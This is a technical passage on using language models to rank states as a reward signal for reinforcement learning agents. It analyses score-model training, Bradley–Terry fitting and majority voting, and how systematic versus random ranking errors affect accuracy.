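In Pistonball, the order partly reversed. Five pistons in a row, each controlled by its own agent, must move up and down to push a ball from right to left. Teams trained on rankings from Llama-3.1 8B and Llama-3.1 70B found the best policy within 18,000 steps. The team trained on GPT-4o's rankings learned somewhat more slowly but still found useful policies. Lin and colleagues attribute the delay to GPT-4o's difficulty with the physical mechanism described in the prompt.

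This is weak evidence that Llama-3.1 8B ranked better, because the delay was slight and each curve averages only three training runs. But it does count against the claim that a more capable model always makes a better ranker. GPT-4o is far stronger than Llama-3.1 8B on general tests, yet it showed no visible benefit here. Ranking requires understanding one mechanism in one prompt, which general tests may not measure.

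In these experiments, Lin and colleagues used a compressed version of Llama-3.1 70B that stores each parameter in roughly three or four bits instead of the usual sixteen. Compression makes the model faster and easier to run but more prone to errors, so two rankers with the same number of parameters can differ in accuracy. The model's slower learning in Two-Switch may therefore reflect the compression rather than the limits of a 70-billion-parameter model.

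A prompt may also work with a strong model but mislead a weaker one. In the earlier, single-agent study, Lin and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot, Hopper, to move forward without falling. They prompted the ranker to compare the robot's speed in two consecutive states. The agents did well with rankings from GPT-4 and Llama-3 70B. With Mixtral and Llama-3 8B, the potential-difference reward did worse than the direct reward. Lin and colleagues suspect that the weaker models' rankings rewarded constantly speeding up rather than just moving forward. They had no ground truth, so they could not check whether the rankings were at fault.

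### Familiar rules and unfamiliar ones

The same model can rank states badly when the rules of a game change. *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues, 2024) tested this with Wordle. In Wordle, the player guesses a hidden word, and each letter of the guess turns green if it is in the right place, yellow if it is in the word but in the wrong place, and black if it is not in the word.

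Klissarov and colleagues trained a reward on a language model's rankings in Wordle, and it correlated almost perfectly with the value of each position under near-optimal play. They then changed the meaning of the colours. In this new game, Eldrow, the unmodified model's feedback correlated very poorly with the value of the positions. The model probably kept applying the usual meaning of the colours. If so, the errors were systematic, and a larger model trained on even more text about Wordle might make them too.

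Images can also be unfamiliar to a model. For MetaWorld, the ranker was PaliGemma, a model with about 3 billion parameters that accepts images as input. On a task called sweep-into, agents trained on its feedback succeeded only 15% of the time. To test whether PaliGemma understood the images, Klissarov and colleagues measured its perplexity, or how badly it predicts a text, on correct captions for them. The perplexity was 16.03, meaning PaliGemma was on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing each token from 16 equally likely ones. They took this as a sign of poor understanding.

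They then trained PaliGemma further on pictures from the task with captions by GPT-4o. About 100 captioned pictures were enough to greatly improve the agent's success without adding parameters, and the model's scores on general tests of image understanding fell only slightly. In this case, the small model was limited more by its lack of knowledge about the task than by its size.

Ranking states also seems to require less capability than playing well. Klissarov and colleagues had GPT-4o choose actions directly in four settings (web pages, Wordle, NetHack and MetaWorld) and compared it with agents trained on feedback from Llama 3 or PaliGemma. GPT-4o matched these agents on web pages and did worse in the other three settings. The comparison is not entirely even, because the trained agents could practise and GPT-4o could not. In a separate test, language models predicted the next observation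 correctly 65% of the time on web pages, 28% in Wordle and never in NetHack, so a model can evidently recognise progress in NetHack without being able to predict the next screen.

These results are consistent with the large gap between Llama-3 8B and Llama-3 70B in the grids with locks. Klissarov and colleagues drew their observations at random from whole episodes, so the two observations in many pairs were probably far apart. On a grid with a key, a door and a goal, their reward rose when the agent picked up the key and when it opened the door. In the grids with locks, most queries were about ordinary single steps, which are harder to judge, and the small model did badly there.

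## Ranking directly and ranking through a trained score model

The agent learns from the score model and never receives the ranker's answers. In Lin and colleagues' grids, the score model was usually more accurate than the ranker whose answers it was trained on. The table gives the score models' accuracy on 1,000 pairs per grid and, in parentheses, the share of the ranker's errors that disappeared.

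| Source of the training answers | NoLock | Lock | MultiLock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 77% (26%) | 55% (2%) | 66% (19%) |
| Mixtral | 89% (54%) | 74% (26%) | 66% (15%) |
| Llama-3 70B | 98% (71%) | 97% (73%) | 96% (60%) |
| GPT-4 | 100% (no errors to remove) | 98% (0%) | 99% (0%) |

In Lock, for example, Llama-3 70B misordered 11% of pairs when asked directly, while its score model misordered 3%, a reduction of 8 errors in every 11. These reductions are imprecise when error rates are low, because the rates are rounded. A fall from 7% to 2% could be a reduction of anywhere from 62% to 80%.

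Training a score model helped a fairly good ranker most and did not make the weakest one accurate. It removed 60% to 73% of Llama-3 70B's errors but only 2% to 26% of Llama-3 8B's, and Llama-3 8B's one-point gain in Lock could easily be due to chance. The gap between the two models in Lock grew from 35 points to 42. Mixtral gained 9 points there, reaching 74%, which was still too low for agents to learn the task.

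### Why random errors shrink the scores but keep their order

Suppose state b is better than state a, and the ranker gets the pair wrong with probability e, independently each time. Write d for the score difference s(b) − s(a). The average loss on this pair is

L(d) = −(1 − e) log sigmoid(d) − e log sigmoid(−d).

Its slope is sigmoid(d) − (1 − e), so the loss is lowest where sigmoid(d) = 1 − e, which gives

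d = log((1 − e)/e).

For a ranker with 90% accuracy, the best difference is log 9, about 2.20. At 60% it is log 1.5, about 0.41, and at 54% it is about 0.16. The difference shrinks as errors become more common, but it stays positive as long as e is below one half, so b still scores higher. At 50% accuracy the difference is zero, and at 40% it is −0.41, which reverses the order.

Experiments with text show the same pattern. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) reversed labels in four preference datasets and found that reward models performed about as well as before until 30–40% of the labels were reversed. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained two reward models this way, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The average score gap between preferred and rejected answers shrank much faster, halving when about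 16% of labels were reversed for the smaller model and 33% for the larger.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) used arbitrary labels instead of reversed ones. Accuracy on a standard benchmark fell from 84.3% to 75.7% when half the training labels were arbitrary, and to 53.2%, close to chance, when all of them were.

The true error rates in such experiments are higher than the share of labels the experimenters changed, because the original labels also contain mistakes. The people Wu recruited agreed with the existing labels on only 56% of pairs. Label errors can also do harm that a reward model's accuracy doesn't show. When Wu used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers, the benefit over picking at random shrank steadily as more labels were reversed, and disappeared at 50%.

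### How a score model can beat its ranker

The formula for d describes the average over many answers. If a pair has only one answer, the loss keeps falling as the scores move further apart in the direction of that answer, even if it is wrong. If neither state appears in another pair or resembles a state that does, the score model copies the ranker's answer and is no more accurate than the ranker on that pair.

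To do better, the score model has to combine evidence from several answers. It can do this if the same pair comes up more than once, if chains of comparisons connect the same states, or if it gives similar states similar scores.

Similarity is the easiest to work through. Three layouts of the key-and-door grid could differ only in which row the agent and the key occupy. In each, the agent doesn't have the key and takes one step toward it, from three squares away to two. When asked whether the step is good, the ranker answers "Yes", "No" and "Yes", so its second answer is wrong. A score model that could give every state an unrelated score would reproduce all three answers, including the wrong one.

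Now suppose the network responds only to the distance from the key. A single difference d then has to serve all three pairs, and the loss

−2 log sigmoid(d) − log sigmoid(−d)

is lowest where sigmoid(d) = 2/3, or d ≈ 0.69. The score model gets all three pairs right. It fails only if at least two of the three answers are wrong. If each answer is independently right with probability p, the score model's accuracy is therefore

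3p² − 2p³.

Taking the majority of three independent answers raises a ranker's accuracy from 90% to 97.2%, which removes 72% of its errors. The same method raises 60% accuracy to 64.8%, removing 12% of errors, and 54% accuracy to about 56%, removing 4%. A good ranker benefits more because it rarely gets two of the three answers wrong.

The real score models did about as well as this toy example predicts. The next table gives their measured accuracy and, in parentheses, the accuracy predicted from the ranker's direct accuracy.

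| Source of the training answers | NoLock | Lock | MultiLock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 77% (77%) | 55% (56%) | 66% (62%) |
| Mixtral | 89% (85%) | 74% (72%) | 66% (65%) |
| Llama-3 70B | 98% (99%) | 97% (97%) | 96% (97%) |

Lin and colleagues do not make this comparison. The match shows that a modest amount of sharing is enough to explain the gains. It does not prove that evidence from exactly two others was used for each pair, because wider sharing combined with some systematic errors could produce similar numbers.

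We can also only infer which kind of sharing produced them. Lin and colleagues drew pairs with replacement, so some may have come up more than once. However, the random starting positions probably make the number of possible pairs much larger than the few thousand drawn. A repeated pair would also help only if the ranker judged it again each time and sometimes gave a different answer.

Similarity between states is the more likely source. The score models for the grids are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters to every part of the grid, so they can easily treat the same arrangement alike wherever it occurs.

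### What chains of comparisons can correct

Suppose there are four states, where A is far from the goal, B is near it, and C and D are in between. The ranker correctly puts C and D above A, and B above both C and D, but it wrongly puts A above B. If each state's score can take any value, the Bradley–Terry model fits these five answers best with scores of about −0.53 for A, 0 for C and D, and 0.53 for B. The score model therefore ranks B above A, because the four comparisons with C and D outweigh the direct comparison.

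This works because A and B are more than one step apart. It does not work for single steps if the ground truth counts the steps left to the goal and every step changes that count by one. Suppose the ranker contradicts itself by calling every step around a loop of states an improvement. The loop ends where it began, so half of its steps must lead towards the goal and half away from it. Exactly half of the answers are therefore wrong, but the contradiction doesn't show which half. Chains alone were therefore unlikely to help much with the consecutive pairs in the grids.

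Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) argue more generally in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* that reward models depend on similarities between answers. They contrast reward models with a public leaderboard that compared 130 chatbots more than 1.7 million times. Each chatbot had over 26,000 comparisons, enough to estimate its score separately. A reward model for text typically gets only one comparison per answer, or N/2 comparisons for N answers, but estimating N separate scores would take at least on the order of N log N comparisons. The reward model must therefore rely on features that answers have in common, which it also needs to score answers it has never seen.

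Sun and colleagues also found that comparing answers to different prompts produced better reward models than comparing two answers to the same prompt. The advantage was largest when the two answers to the same prompt were of similar quality. Consecutive states are also similar in quality, so including some pairs from different stages of the task may help, though Lin and colleagues did not try this.

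### Errors that similar states share

Sharing also spreads systematic errors. If the key lies in the opposite direction from the goal, a ranker that ignores the lock will answer "No" in all three layouts of the earlier example. The network will then learn a large score difference with the wrong sign and apply it to rows that never appeared in a query.

Average accuracy doesn't reveal this danger. Suppose a ranker is right on 90% of pairs after the door opens and 40% before, with equal numbers of each, for an average of 65%. Pooling the answers within groups of three similar pairs would raise accuracy to 97% after the door opens but lower it to 35% before, so the average would rise only to 66%. A ranker that was right on 65% of both kinds of pair would improve to 72%.

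Mixtral's rise from 65% to 74% in Lock looks more like the second case. The rise is a further reason to doubt that Mixtral ranked states only by straight-line distance, since a score model would have reproduced that mistake.

GPT-4's few errors may have been systematic, though the evidence is thin. Score models that Lin and colleagues trained on the ground truth ordered every test pair correctly in all three grids, so the network was capable of a perfect result. Yet training on GPT-4's answers left accuracy in Lock at 98%, where the toy formula predicts 99.9%. An accuracy of 98% means only about 20 errors in 1,000 pairs, and the score model could have corrected some of GPT-4's errors while adding others.

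A proof in *MARS-RA* makes the same limit explicit. It assumes that the ranker has a hidden score for each robot and that its answers follow the Bradley–Terry model with those scores. As the number of comparisons K grows, the fitted scores approach the hidden ones, with an error bound proportional to 1/√K, so four times as many comparisons halve the bound. But the hidden scores are the ranker's own preferences, and the proof doesn't show whether those preferences are correct.

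The paper's results suggest that many of the ranker's errors were of this stable kind. When Gemini-2.5-Pro compared three robots with one another, its answers formed a cycle (A above B, B above C, C above A) 8.95% of the time, compared with 25% for random answers. If each answer were independently wrong with probability e, the cycle rate would be

e²(1 − e) + e(1 − e)² = e(1 − e).

Gemini's error rates were 23% in Herd Sheep and 30% in Collect Ball, the two tasks with at least three robots. Independent errors at those rates would produce cycles 18% and 21% of the time. The observed cycle rate corresponds to random errors on only about 10% of pairs, so more than half of Gemini's errors may have been consistent misjudgements that fitting scores cannot remove. This estimate is rough, partly because ties can also break up cycles.

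The effect of label errors also depends on which pairs are mislabeled. When Wu reversed 30% of the labels, reversing the pairs with the widest score gaps left the reward signal largely intact, while reversing those with the narrowest gaps nearly destroyed it. This may be because a wrong label on an easy pair conflicts with many correctly labeled similar pairs, whereas there is less evidence to correct a wrong label on a hard pair. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) found in simulations that the learned reward led to worse choices as more of the training pairs became close to 50–50. Language models also tend to err on close pairs, so experiments that place errors at random probably make score models look more robust than they are.

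A score model trained on useless answers may still give scores that follow a pattern. With half the labels reversed, Wu's reward model had nothing real to learn, but its scores had a correlation of 0.39 with text length, compared with 0.16 for clean labels. A score model trained on Llama-3 8B's answers in Lock could similarly give higher scores to one corner of the grid for no good reason.

### Getting the order right

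The training method assumes the Bradley–Terry model, but language models may not make errors in the way it describes. Sun and colleagues argue that this matters less than it seems, because a reward model that picks the best of several answers only needs to put them in the right order. They call this order consistency. For any two items a and b with true rewards r and learned rewards r̂, it requires

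(r̂(a) − r̂(b)) × (r(a) − r(b)) > 0.

Doubling every score doesn't change the ranking. A correct ranking is enough for choosing among finished answers, but an agent that adds up rewards over many steps also depends on the sizes of those rewards.

Sun and colleagues assume that the labeler is never worse than chance on any pair and is more likely to be right when the true difference is larger. A ranker that ignores the lock violates this assumption because it is almost always wrong about certain pairs.

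Their guarantee also applies only to a reward model that agrees with nearly all of the labels. If the labels for a given size of difference are right with probability ξ, the reward model is right with probability at least about ξ². For labels that are 90% accurate, this lower bound is 81%. The result limits how much accuracy can be lost in training, but it does not explain an improvement from 89% to 97%, which requires the score model to disagree with the ranker on at least 8% of pairs.

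Sun and colleagues tested how different training methods cope with label errors. They used an existing reward model as the true reward and had it label 40,000 pairs of chatbot answers, with error rates from 5% to 38% and errors concentrated on pairs with similar rewards. Each newly trained reward model then chose the best of 500 answers, and they checked its choice against the true reward.

A simpler alternative to the Bradley–Terry method is to train a classifier to predict, from a single answer, whether that answer won its comparison, and to use the classifier's confidence as the score. The Bradley–Terry method did better than the classifier when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong, but its results fell further when there were more errors.

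This alternative probably would not work for consecutive states. In a corridor leading to the goal, a state wins against the neighbour behind it and loses to the neighbour ahead. Every state except the two at the ends wins half of its comparisons, however close it is to the goal, so the classifier would give all of these states about the same score. The Bradley–Terry model avoids this problem because it accounts for which state each one was compared with.

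### Asking for scores instead of comparisons

The strongest evidence against training a separate score model comes from work on text. Lee and colleagues tested a direct version, in which the language model's own ratings serve as the reward. Each rating is an average of the numbers from 1 to 10, weighted by the probability the model gives each number. If the model gives 6 a probability of 0.2, 7 a probability of 0.5 and 8 a probability of 0.3, the score is 7.1. Lee and colleagues then rescale the score to lie between −1 and 1.

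The direct version was compared on summary writing with a version that used a reward model trained on pairwise answers from a language model of the same size, PaLM 2 XS. People preferred the direct version's summaries to those of a baseline trained with neither method 74% of the time, compared with 68% for the version that used the trained reward model. Head to head, they preferred the direct version 60% of the time. Both differences were statistically significant.

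Lee and colleagues suggest two reasons. Some information may be lost when a reward model learns from the language model's answers. The reward model may also become stale, because it learned from summaries written before training and the system's summaries become less like them as training continues.

Staleness should be less of a problem in the grids. Lin and colleagues drew states at random from the environment rather than from an untrained agent's attempts, so the score model's training data could include states near the goal from the start. The summary experiment also made two changes at once, using direct feedback instead of a trained reward model and ratings instead of comparisons, so we can't tell from it which change helped.

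*Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (Licht, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) gives a clearer comparison of the two kinds of question because it tests both without training an agent. Language models judged political texts on qualities such as fear of immigration, either by comparing two texts or by rating each from 1 to 9. The study combined the comparisons into Bradley–Terry scores and refined the ratings with probability weighting. When the prompt included example judgements, the ratings generally ordered the texts at least as well as the comparisons did.

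The model that was weakest at comparing texts gained most from rating them instead. Without examples in the prompt, Llama-3.1 8B matched 55% to 59% of human comparisons when it compared texts and 64% to 77% when it rated them. For Qwen-2.5 72B, the two methods were within three points on all three sets of texts. Some models that rank states poorly may therefore contain more information about the states than their comparisons show. However, texts in these sets can differ widely, whereas two states one step apart might receive almost identical ratings.

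*MARS-RA* tested comparisons against scores on tasks with images and robots, and comparisons did better. The scoring method, LMM Score, showed the language model every robot's camera image and asked for a contribution score between 0 and 1 for each robot. Both methods turned their scores into rewards in the same general way. On the three robot tasks, teams trained with LMM Score learned to cooperate only to a limited extent, and their success rates swung widely during training. LMM Score was relatively competitive in Collect Ball, where the objective is explicit. In Overcooked, a cooking game for two agents, the methods performed about equally well on all five layouts.

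The comparison is uneven because the methods use different numbers of queries. *MARS-RA* queries each pair of robots in both orders, which takes 2 queries for two robots, 6 for three and 12 for four. LMM Score appears to use one query for the whole team. Pass Gate has only two robots, so there are no related pairs to share information, and any advantage there must come from the form of the question or from asking twice. *MARS-RA* also fits its Bradley–Terry model afresh at every decision, with no network to carry information from one state to the next. Its results therefore support comparing over rating in some visual tasks, but they do not test the kind of score model used in the grids.

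### New layouts and repeated training runs

Lin and colleagues do not state whether the 1,000 test pairs were separate from the pairs used to train the score models. Overlap usually inflates accuracy because the network can memorise the right answers. Here, the training data contain the ranker's answers, so a network that memorised them would be exactly as accurate as the ranker, and memorisation cannot explain the rise from 89% to 97%. Accuracy could still be lower on layouts the score model has never seen, which the agent will encounter.

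A better test would keep whole layouts out of training, not just individual pairs. Licht and colleagues did something similar with small networks trained to score texts. They set aside 100 texts from each collection and measured how well the networks ranked them. With 2,000 human-labelled pairs, a network far smaller than the largest language models they tested matched or beat almost all of the language models' ratings. This is encouraging for score models trained on a few thousand pairs, although the labels came from people and Licht and colleagues did not test whether a network can be more accurate than the labels it was trained on.

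The accuracy table also gives only one figure for each score model. A network's accuracy depends on its random starting weights and the order of its training data, and Lin and colleagues do not report how much accuracy varies between training runs. They trained five agents for each reward, but that measures variation among agents using the same scores. Without repeated training of the score models, it is hard to know how much of Mixtral's 6-point gain in MultiLock would recur.

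The length of training may also matter, because a network often learns broad patterns first and memorises individual wrong answers later, so stopping at the right moment can raise its accuracy. Lin and colleagues tuned the training settings by hand, using 120 to 250 passes through the data depending on the grid, and do not say which measure they used to choose them. If they used accuracy against the ground truth, the reported figures may be higher than someone without a ground truth could achieve. Training each score model five times with fixed settings would show how stable the gains are, without any extra queries to the ranker.

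## What asking the same question again can correct

Voting over repeated queries combines answers about a single pair of states, unlike a score model, which combines answers about similar states. How much voting helps depends on how the ranker's errors are distributed across pairs, which its average accuracy doesn't show.

### Independent errors

Voting works best if the ranker is equally accurate on every pair and each answer is right or wrong independently of the others. If one answer is right with probability p, the majority of an odd number n of answers is right with probability

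Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k from (n + 1)/2 to n.

Here k is the number of right answers, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n answers are right. For five votes at 60% accuracy, the sum has terms for three, four and five right answers: 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 ≈ 0.68.

The table gives the accuracy of the majority answer. The 54% and 65% rows match the accuracy of Llama-3 8B and Mixtral in the grid with one lock.

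| One answer | 3 votes | 5 votes | 9 or 10 votes | 25 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54% | 56% | 57% | 60% | 66% |
| 60% | 65% | 68% | 73% | 85% |
| 65% | 72% | 76% | 83% | 94% |
| 90% | 97% | 99% | 99.9% | almost 100% |

Nine and ten votes share a column because the tenth vote doesn't change accuracy if a coin toss settles ties. The tenth vote matters only when the first nine split 5–4 and it goes to the losing side, creating a tie. The coin toss then makes a right decision wrong exactly as often as it makes a wrong decision right.

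Voting helps least when a ranker is only slightly more accurate than chance. If p is the probability that a single vote is correct, the number of votes needed to reach a given accuracy is roughly proportional to 1/(p − ½)² when p is near ½, so a ranker at 55% needs about four times as many votes as one at 60%.

Lin and colleagues created these favourable conditions artificially in one experiment. They inserted random errors into correct rankings until accuracy fell to a chosen level between 60% and 90%, and repeated this on several copies to imitate up to ten queries. The results for agents trained on these rankings therefore apply to random errors, which may not be the kind a real language model makes.

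### Three rankers with the same average accuracy

Real pairs differ in difficulty. Consider three rankers that are each right 60% of the time on average:

- The uniform ranker is right 60% of the time on every pair.
- The fixed ranker is always right on 60% of the pairs and always wrong on the other 40%.
- The split ranker is right 90% of the time on half of the pairs and 30% of the time on the other half. A small model might behave this way in the key-and-door grid if it judges moves well once the door is open but usually misjudges them before.

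| Ranker | 1 vote | 5 votes | 25 votes | Unlimited votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 60% | 68% | 85% | 100% |
| Fixed | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Split | 60% | 58% | 51% | 50% |

With more votes, the majority settles on the answer the ranker gives most often for that pair. Accuracy therefore approaches the share of pairs on which the ranker's most frequent answer is right, which is 100% for the uniform ranker, 60% for the fixed ranker and 50% for the split ranker. Voting harms the split ranker because accuracy on half the pairs falls from 30% to almost zero, which outweighs the rise from 90% to 100% on the other half.

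Position bias can produce errors like the fixed ranker's. If the experimenter always lists the states in the same order, a model that favours the first one will favour it in every repetition. Lee and colleagues found this bias especially in smaller models, which experimenters would most like to improve by voting.

Finding the ceiling requires a ground truth, because two rankers can be equally consistent and have different ceilings. The split ranker gives the same answer twice on 70% of pairs. So would a ranker that was right 90% of the time on half of the pairs and 70% on the other half, but unlimited voting would bring that ranker to 100% accuracy.

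If the correct rankings are known, the experimenter can estimate the ceiling on accuracy from repeated queries by asking the ranker about each test pair around 20 times and counting the pairs for which most answers are correct. The estimate is rough when the answers split almost evenly on many pairs, because 20 queries may not show which answer the ranker gives more often.

Lin and colleagues tested repeated queries on Mixtral because they found it the most inconsistent of their four rankers. Llama-3 8B, the weakest ranker in the study, was less accurate than Mixtral in all three grids but more consistent, so a larger share of its errors was presumably systematic. If so, voting would help it less than its error rate suggests.

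### How many independent votes the answers are worth

We can also describe the problem using r, the correlation between two answers to the same pair, counting each answer as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. When r is 0, knowing whether one answer is right doesn't help us predict whether the next one is, and when r is 1, every further answer is the same as the first.

*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* derives the value of correlated votes from the variance of their average. This 2026 paper adds up n variances of p(1 − p) and n(n − 1) covariances of r p(1 − p), then divides by n²:

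Variance of the average = p(1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)r] / n.

Independent votes would have a variance of p(1 − p)/n, so n correlated votes are worth

n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

independent ones. With r = 0.5, ten votes are worth 10/5.5, or about 1.8. As n grows, the value approaches 1/r, so even a thousand votes would be worth less than two.

Repeated ratings from the same model can be highly correlated. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) collected ten ratings from the same model for each item in a set called VerifyBench. Across 21 combinations of model and prompt condition, the correlation between ratings ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten ratings were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. For the least correlated model in one comparison, doubling the number of ratings to twenty raised the equivalent number only from 1.81 to 1.89. The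 correlation showed no apparent relation to model size. The model with the most correlated ratings had 1 billion parameters, and the next had 26 billion.

An accurate model repeats its answers too, so high correlation doesn't show that a model is wrong. The effective number of votes also doesn't predict whether voting will help. For the three imaginary rankers, r is the variance of accuracy across pairs divided by 0.6 × 0.4. This gives 0 for the uniform ranker, 1 for the fixed ranker and 0.375 for the split ranker, so five of the split ranker's votes count as two independent votes.

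Another ranker might be right 75% of the time on four fifths of the pairs and always wrong on the rest. Like the split ranker, it has an average accuracy of 60% and an r of 0.375. But five votes raise its accuracy to 72% and unlimited votes raise it to 80%, whereas the split ranker gets worse with more votes. The formula measures how steady the average vote is, and two rankers with equally steady votes can reach very different accuracies when the number of votes is unlimited.

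### What the proof in MARS-RA guarantees

Fitting Bradley–Terry scores to many comparisons has the same limit as voting, because the proof in *MARS-RA* only shows that the scores approach the ranker's own preferences. For n robots, K comparisons, fitted scores ĉ and preferences c*, its Proposition 1 states that, with probability at least 1 − 1/n²,

‖ĉ − c*‖ / √n ≤ C √(n log n / K).

The left side is the typical error in a robot's score. The constant C depends on which robots the ranker compares, and the comparisons must connect all the robots, directly or through others. The guarantee is weak for small teams. It holds with a probability of at least 75% for two robots and about 94% for four.

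In the proof, each answer pulls the fitted scores slightly to one side of c* or the other. These random pulls partly cancel, so their total grows only in proportion to √K. The curvature of the loss around its minimum grows in proportion to K, and greater curvature means that a given pull moves the scores less. The error is therefore at most about the ratio of the two, √K/K = 1/√K.

The pulls cancel only if they average zero at c*. To ensure this, the proof assumes that the answers follow the Bradley–Terry model with c* as the scores. This assumption also implies that the ranker picks the higher-scoring robot more than half the time. The answers must also be independent, because sixteen copies of one answer would all pull in the same direction.

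Proposition 2 assumes that c* equals the robots' true Shapley values, a game-theory measure of how much each member adds to a team on average. Under this assumption, the fitted scores approach the true values, apart from a constant added to all of them. *MARS-RA* offers this as an idealised interpretation and does not claim that its method recovers true Shapley values in practice.

Voting gets the order right even under the weaker assumption that the ranker favours the better state more than half the time on every pair. The uniform ranker meets this condition, but the fixed and split rankers do not. The teams in *MARS-RA* succeeded more often with more comparisons, which suggests that at least some of the models' errors were random.

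### A stable verdict can still be wrong

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, measured how many repetitions a language model needs before its majority verdict settles. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each compared two responses to 29 questions, 50 times per question. The responses were deliberately close in quality. On average, 13.6% of the answers to a question went against the model's own majority, but the instability was very uneven. The median was only 4% for GPT-4o-mini and 6% for GPT-4.1-mini, while the least stable questions reached 46% and 56%. (A figure above 50% is possible because the models could declare a tie.)

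Yagubyan then drew smaller samples from the 50 answers and checked whether their majority matched the majority of all 50:

| Questions | Answers needed to match 90% of the time | Answers needed to match 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| All 29 | 3 | 11 |
| 14 more stable questions | 1 | 3 |
| 15 less stable questions | 15 | more than 50 |

A single answer matched 86.6% of the time. In the paper's abstract, the 15 answers required for less stable questions are mentioned right after the 95% figure, but in the results 15 answers reach only 90%.

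These numbers measure stability. Yagubyan had no ground truth to check the answers against, although the paper calls answers that differ from the majority "incorrect". The fixed ranker in the earlier example would match its final verdict after one answer and still be wrong on 40% of pairs. With eleven votes, the split ranker would match its final verdict on 96% of pairs but match the truth on only 54%.

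There is also direct evidence that errors persist after many repetitions. After 50 answers each, the two models' verdicts still differed on 7 of the 29 questions. GPT-4.1-mini's verdict was a tie in three of those cases, but at least one model was wrong wherever one response was better. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning also changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases.

The majority of 50 answers isn't always the answer the model would give most often over many more queries. If a model favours one response 52% of the time, the majority of 50 answers will favour the other one about 39% of the time, counting half of the ties. Settling such close questions takes many queries, and may matter little if the responses are nearly equal.

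### Voting and reasoning on text

Studies that check majority votes over repeated answers against reference answers mostly find small gains. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) asked four models 30 questions about legal documents, sending the identical request twelve times for each question. Taking the majority of three answers instead of one tripled the cost and changed accuracy by between −0.40 and +0.41 percentage points. With so few questions, the study could have missed a small benefit, but if random errors had been large, voting would have produced a clearer gain.

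*Rating Roulette* (2025) found a clearer benefit. The majority of three runs agreed with human judgments more often than a single run did on average, and for DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3 it was more accurate than even the best single run. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could check that a long research report or a record of a coding session met a stated requirement, and also found that voting helped, with diminishing returns. The binomial formula predicts diminishing returns even when errors are independent, so they are not by themselves evidence of systematic error.

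Asking a model to reason before it answers can help far more than voting. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested small Qwen 3 models on RewardBench, a collection of response pairs in which one response is known to be better. Voting used exactly three times the computation of a single answer, which suggests that each vote combined three answers. The table covers two of RewardBench's four categories, Chat Hard (subtle comparisons between chatbot responses) and Reasoning (problems in mathematics and code). The prediction column shows what three independent votes would achieve if every pair were equally hard.

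| Model and category | One answer | Predicted for three votes | Measured with voting | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, Chat Hard | 46.6% | 44.9% | 45.6% | 60.1% |
| 1.7B, mathematics and code | 65.8% | 72.9% | 65.7% | 86.9% |
| 4B, Chat Hard | 60.1% | 64.9% | 61.7% | 78.8% |
| 4B, mathematics and code | 77.1% | 86.6% | 77.8% | 96.1% |

In mathematics and code, voting improved the 4B model by only 0.7 points, compared with a predicted 9.5, so the model must have repeated most of its errors from one answer to the next. Reasoning improved it by 19 points and needed only 2.45 times the computation of a single answer.

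Reasoning can correct errors that voting leaves in place because it changes the answer the model gives most often. On Chat Hard, the 4B model got 22.5% of pairs right only with reasoning and 4.0% right only without it. So the model was able to get many of the pairs right that voting still got wrong.

Reasoning did not substantially improve every weak model. The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, rose only from 44.5% to 46.6% on Chat Hard, and 7% of its answers with reasoning were not in the required format. If those answers were counted as errors, it was right on about half of the rest, which is what guessing would achieve.

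The comparison suggests trying a reasoning prompt before asking for repeated answers, but reasoning may help less with state ranking than it did there. Lin and colleagues' prompts include a worked example with its reasoning, so their accuracy figures may already reflect part of the benefit. Jayarao and colleagues applied voting only to answers given without reasoning. Voting might work better on answers with reasoning, because a model can reason differently each time and make different mistakes.

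### Majority labels and vote shares

Once the ranker has answered the same question five times, the experimenter can train the score model on the majority answer or on all five answers. Lin and colleagues use all five, which they show is equivalent to replacing the 0-or-1 label in the cross-entropy loss with the share of answers that chose each ordering.

A majority label is the same for a 3–2 vote and a 5–0 vote. If the scores are fitted to vote shares instead, and no other pairs influence them, the best difference between the two states' scores is log(3/2) ≈ 0.41 for a 3–2 vote and log 4 ≈ 1.39 for a 4–1 vote. A 5–0 vote, like a single answer, has no finite best difference. Lin and colleagues describe the difference as proportional to the ranker's confidence, but it grows faster than proportionally as the vote approaches unanimity.

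Majority labels and vote shares put an isolated pair in the same order, but they can disagree when the score model combines similar pairs. Suppose the score model treats three pairs alike, and the ranker's five answers split 3–2 for the wrong state on two of them and 5–0 for the right state on the third. With majority labels, two of the three labels are wrong, so the score model learns the wrong order. Vote shares count all fifteen answers, nine of which are right, so the score model learns the right order.

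If the ranker is instead unanimously wrong on one pair and right by 3–2 on the other two, vote shares produce the wrong order and majority labels produce the right one. Vote shares are therefore better when unanimous answers are more often right than divided ones, but they can be worse when the ranker has strong systematic errors.

If errors were independent and each answer had a 60% chance of being right, the majority of all fifteen answers would be right 78.7% of the time. Taking the majority for each of the three pairs, and then the majority of those three results, would be right 76.2% of the time, so discarding the vote shares lowers accuracy by 2.5 points.

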